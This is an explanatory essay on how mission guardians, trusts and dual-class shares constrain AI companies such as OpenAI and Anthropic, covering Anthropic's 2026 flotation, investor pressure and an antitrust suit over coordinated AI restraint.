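OpenAI's new structure took effect in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company and appoints all its directors. On matters of safety and security, the directors "must solely consider the Mission" and may not take profit into account. A committee of the foundation can also stop the company from releasing a model.

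These safeguards are stronger on paper than those at most companies, but the people who hold them may be reluctant to use them, because all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Fried and Reiter think that, for now, these directors are more likely to let profit come before the mission than to repeat the confrontation of 2023. Fried and Reiter worry more about who will hold these powers in twenty years.

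### Whether guardians do more harm than good

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little to protect the mission, because founders, investors and staff who own shares all pressure them against it. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. Nobody can remove them for making bad decisions, and their pay can't depend on how well they serve humanity because nobody can measure that.

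Mission guardians failed at two of the three companies studied, but three companies are too few to estimate how often guardians fail. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI became less safe. Two of its most safety-minded leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left and started competing companies, but they might have left anyway. Gioino points out that neither gave their new company mission guardians.

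Both cases show the limits of a board's formal power. The boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI could give orders, but they needed cooperation from people who had other options. Unilever could transfer Ben & Jerry's Israeli business, and OpenAI's staff could go to Microsoft. A board that wants to enforce a costly standard therefore has to persuade the people who must carry it out, whatever the company's charter allows.

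Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors, but a large majority of shareholders could change the trust without its trustees' consent. Anthropic did not disclose how large, but its advisers said the threshold would rise over time. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes how their power to elect directors would grow in stages.

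Fried and Reiter call the investors' power to dismiss trustees a "kill switch" and think it makes the arrangement workable. It gives trustees a reason to avoid extreme decisions. Investors would also hesitate to dismiss trustees who were preventing a real catastrophe, because the public or the government might react. But trustees may also give in to investors on important questions that fall short of a catastrophe, and most disagreements about standards are of this kind.

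Investors' power to remove the trust depended on the share of votes required, which was undisclosed. The seven founders owned about 13 per cent of the company early in 2026, so they could block removal on their own only if the threshold was above about 87 per cent. If it was 75 per cent, they would have needed support from holders of roughly another 12 per cent.

### Who controls Anthropic after its flotation

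Anthropic changed this arrangement before it went public. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked shareholders in September 2026 to give the founders voting control over most matters. The prospectus it filed in October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
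|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

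The founders' Class F share lets them choose the directors the trust does not elect. On a seven-seat board like the one Anthropic had in October, the trust would choose four directors and the founders three. Public shareholders can vote, but they cannot outvote the founders.

The trust already has the right to elect a majority of the board. It began with one director out of five and was due to gain a majority by May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic raised $6 billion, which it did long ago. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in the month Anthropic filed the prospectus, only three of the trust's four directors were in place, on a board with six members, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Whether the trust has a working majority therefore depends partly on how quickly it appoints directors.

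Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the Class F share works. If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. It lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Until then, issuing new shares cannot dilute it.

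The founders can also keep control while owning very little of the company. Each has about 240 million shares, so together they own about 9 per cent of Anthropic, and they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings. After doing so, they would own about 2 per cent and still have 50.1 per cent of the general vote. If they had ten-vote shares like those of Google's founders, a 2 per cent stake would give them only about 17 per cent of the vote.

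Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, outside investors can no longer use the kill switch on their own, which weakens Fried and Reiter's reason for thinking it protects them. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and nearly all its staff defeated the directors after the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's founders and staff could get a similar result by voting.

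That may still be better for the mission than giving the power to outside investors, if Anthropic's staff joined because they believe in its purpose. But employees who own valuable shares have a lot to lose from a costly standard. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. In October, its four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

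Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, above the range it had expected, and the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened 34 per cent higher, at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Investors were clearly willing to buy shares that gave them little control. They might have paid more for shares with full voting rights, so the structure may still have reduced what Anthropic raised.

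### Anthropic's promises and Google's

Google's 2004 promises were specific but not legally binding. Anyone could see in 2012 that Google had begun charging merchants for inclusion in its shopping results, but shareholders had no right to make an ordinary company like Google keep a promise to users. Securities law prohibits a misleading prospectus, but Google could comply by meaning what it wrote in 2004, even if it later changed its mind.

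Anthropic's main promise has legal force but is much vaguer. Its charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors have a legal duty to balance that aim against shareholders' interests. The duty doesn't specify which customers to refuse, so the directors could probably have accepted or rejected the Pentagon's terms without breaking the law.

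OpenAI's charter bars directors from considering profit on safety and security issues, but leaves them to decide what safety requires. A company that wanted firmer protection could put a specific prohibition in its charter and require an independent body's consent to remove it. However, that prohibition may become harmful or irrelevant as the technology changes.

Anthropic's charitable plans are more generous than Google's were. Anthropic put about 5 per cent of the company into a public benefit fund, a stake worth about $70 billion at the flotation price, whereas Google's founders planned to give a foundation about 1 per cent of the company's equity and profits. Neither commitment requires the company to turn down profitable business.

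### Whether legal protection can outlast the need for capital

Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*, argued in a June 2026 talk that funding from shareholders erodes a company's founding principles over time. He urged AI companies to adopt other forms of oversight before investor pressure makes that too difficult, according to Snappr's *Eric Ries Warns of a Looming AI Governance Crisis*.

Etsy fits this argument well, because it had no legal protection when it got into financial trouble. OpenAI's conversion also fits, because management and a major investor wanted changes but two attorneys general had the legal power to preserve the non-profit's control. Google fits less well, because its founders had enough votes to resist investors and the company still dropped several standards.

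Lévesque is more sceptical. She thinks the leading AI companies favour profit whatever their legal structure, because AI is so expensive that they must all keep raising money. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is an exception, but another of its decisions fits her account. In February 2026 it said it would no longer pause work on a model it considered potentially dangerous if a competitor had released a model at least as good. By then the trust had the right to elect most of the directors.

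OpenAI depends heavily on new funding. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would need almost $44 billion to cover another year of losses.

Investors have influence whether or not they can vote, because they can refuse to fund the next round. SoftBank used this influence to get OpenAI's profit cap removed. OpenAI's safety committee can legally stop the release of a model, but a long delay could scare off the investors the company depends on. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to relax their conditions if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable price.

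Anthropic is under less immediate pressure, since it roughly breaks even before financing costs and has just raised a lot of money. But it has committed to buying computing power, so it must also keep growing. No share structure can protect a standard for long if the company runs out of cash, and directors who foresee this may drop the standard well before it happens.

### Agreeing on restraint with rivals

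Even a well-funded company may achieve little by holding back alone. Fried and Reiter expect competitors without guardians to take the profitable opportunities that companies with guardians decline. One remedy is for all rivals to adopt the same standard. Shleifer's factory owner could stop employing children without being undercut if every other factory owner stopped too.

US antitrust law makes such agreements risky, because it generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. A good motive may not be a defence. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would encourage cheap, unsafe work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

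On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers cite the companies' public support for slowing AI development as evidence of an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

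The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed with one another, because companies may lawfully make similar decisions independently. Even if the case fails, it could discourage executives from discussing restraint with one another. It would be safer for them to campaign together for a law that slows everyone down, because US antitrust law generally allows such campaigning.
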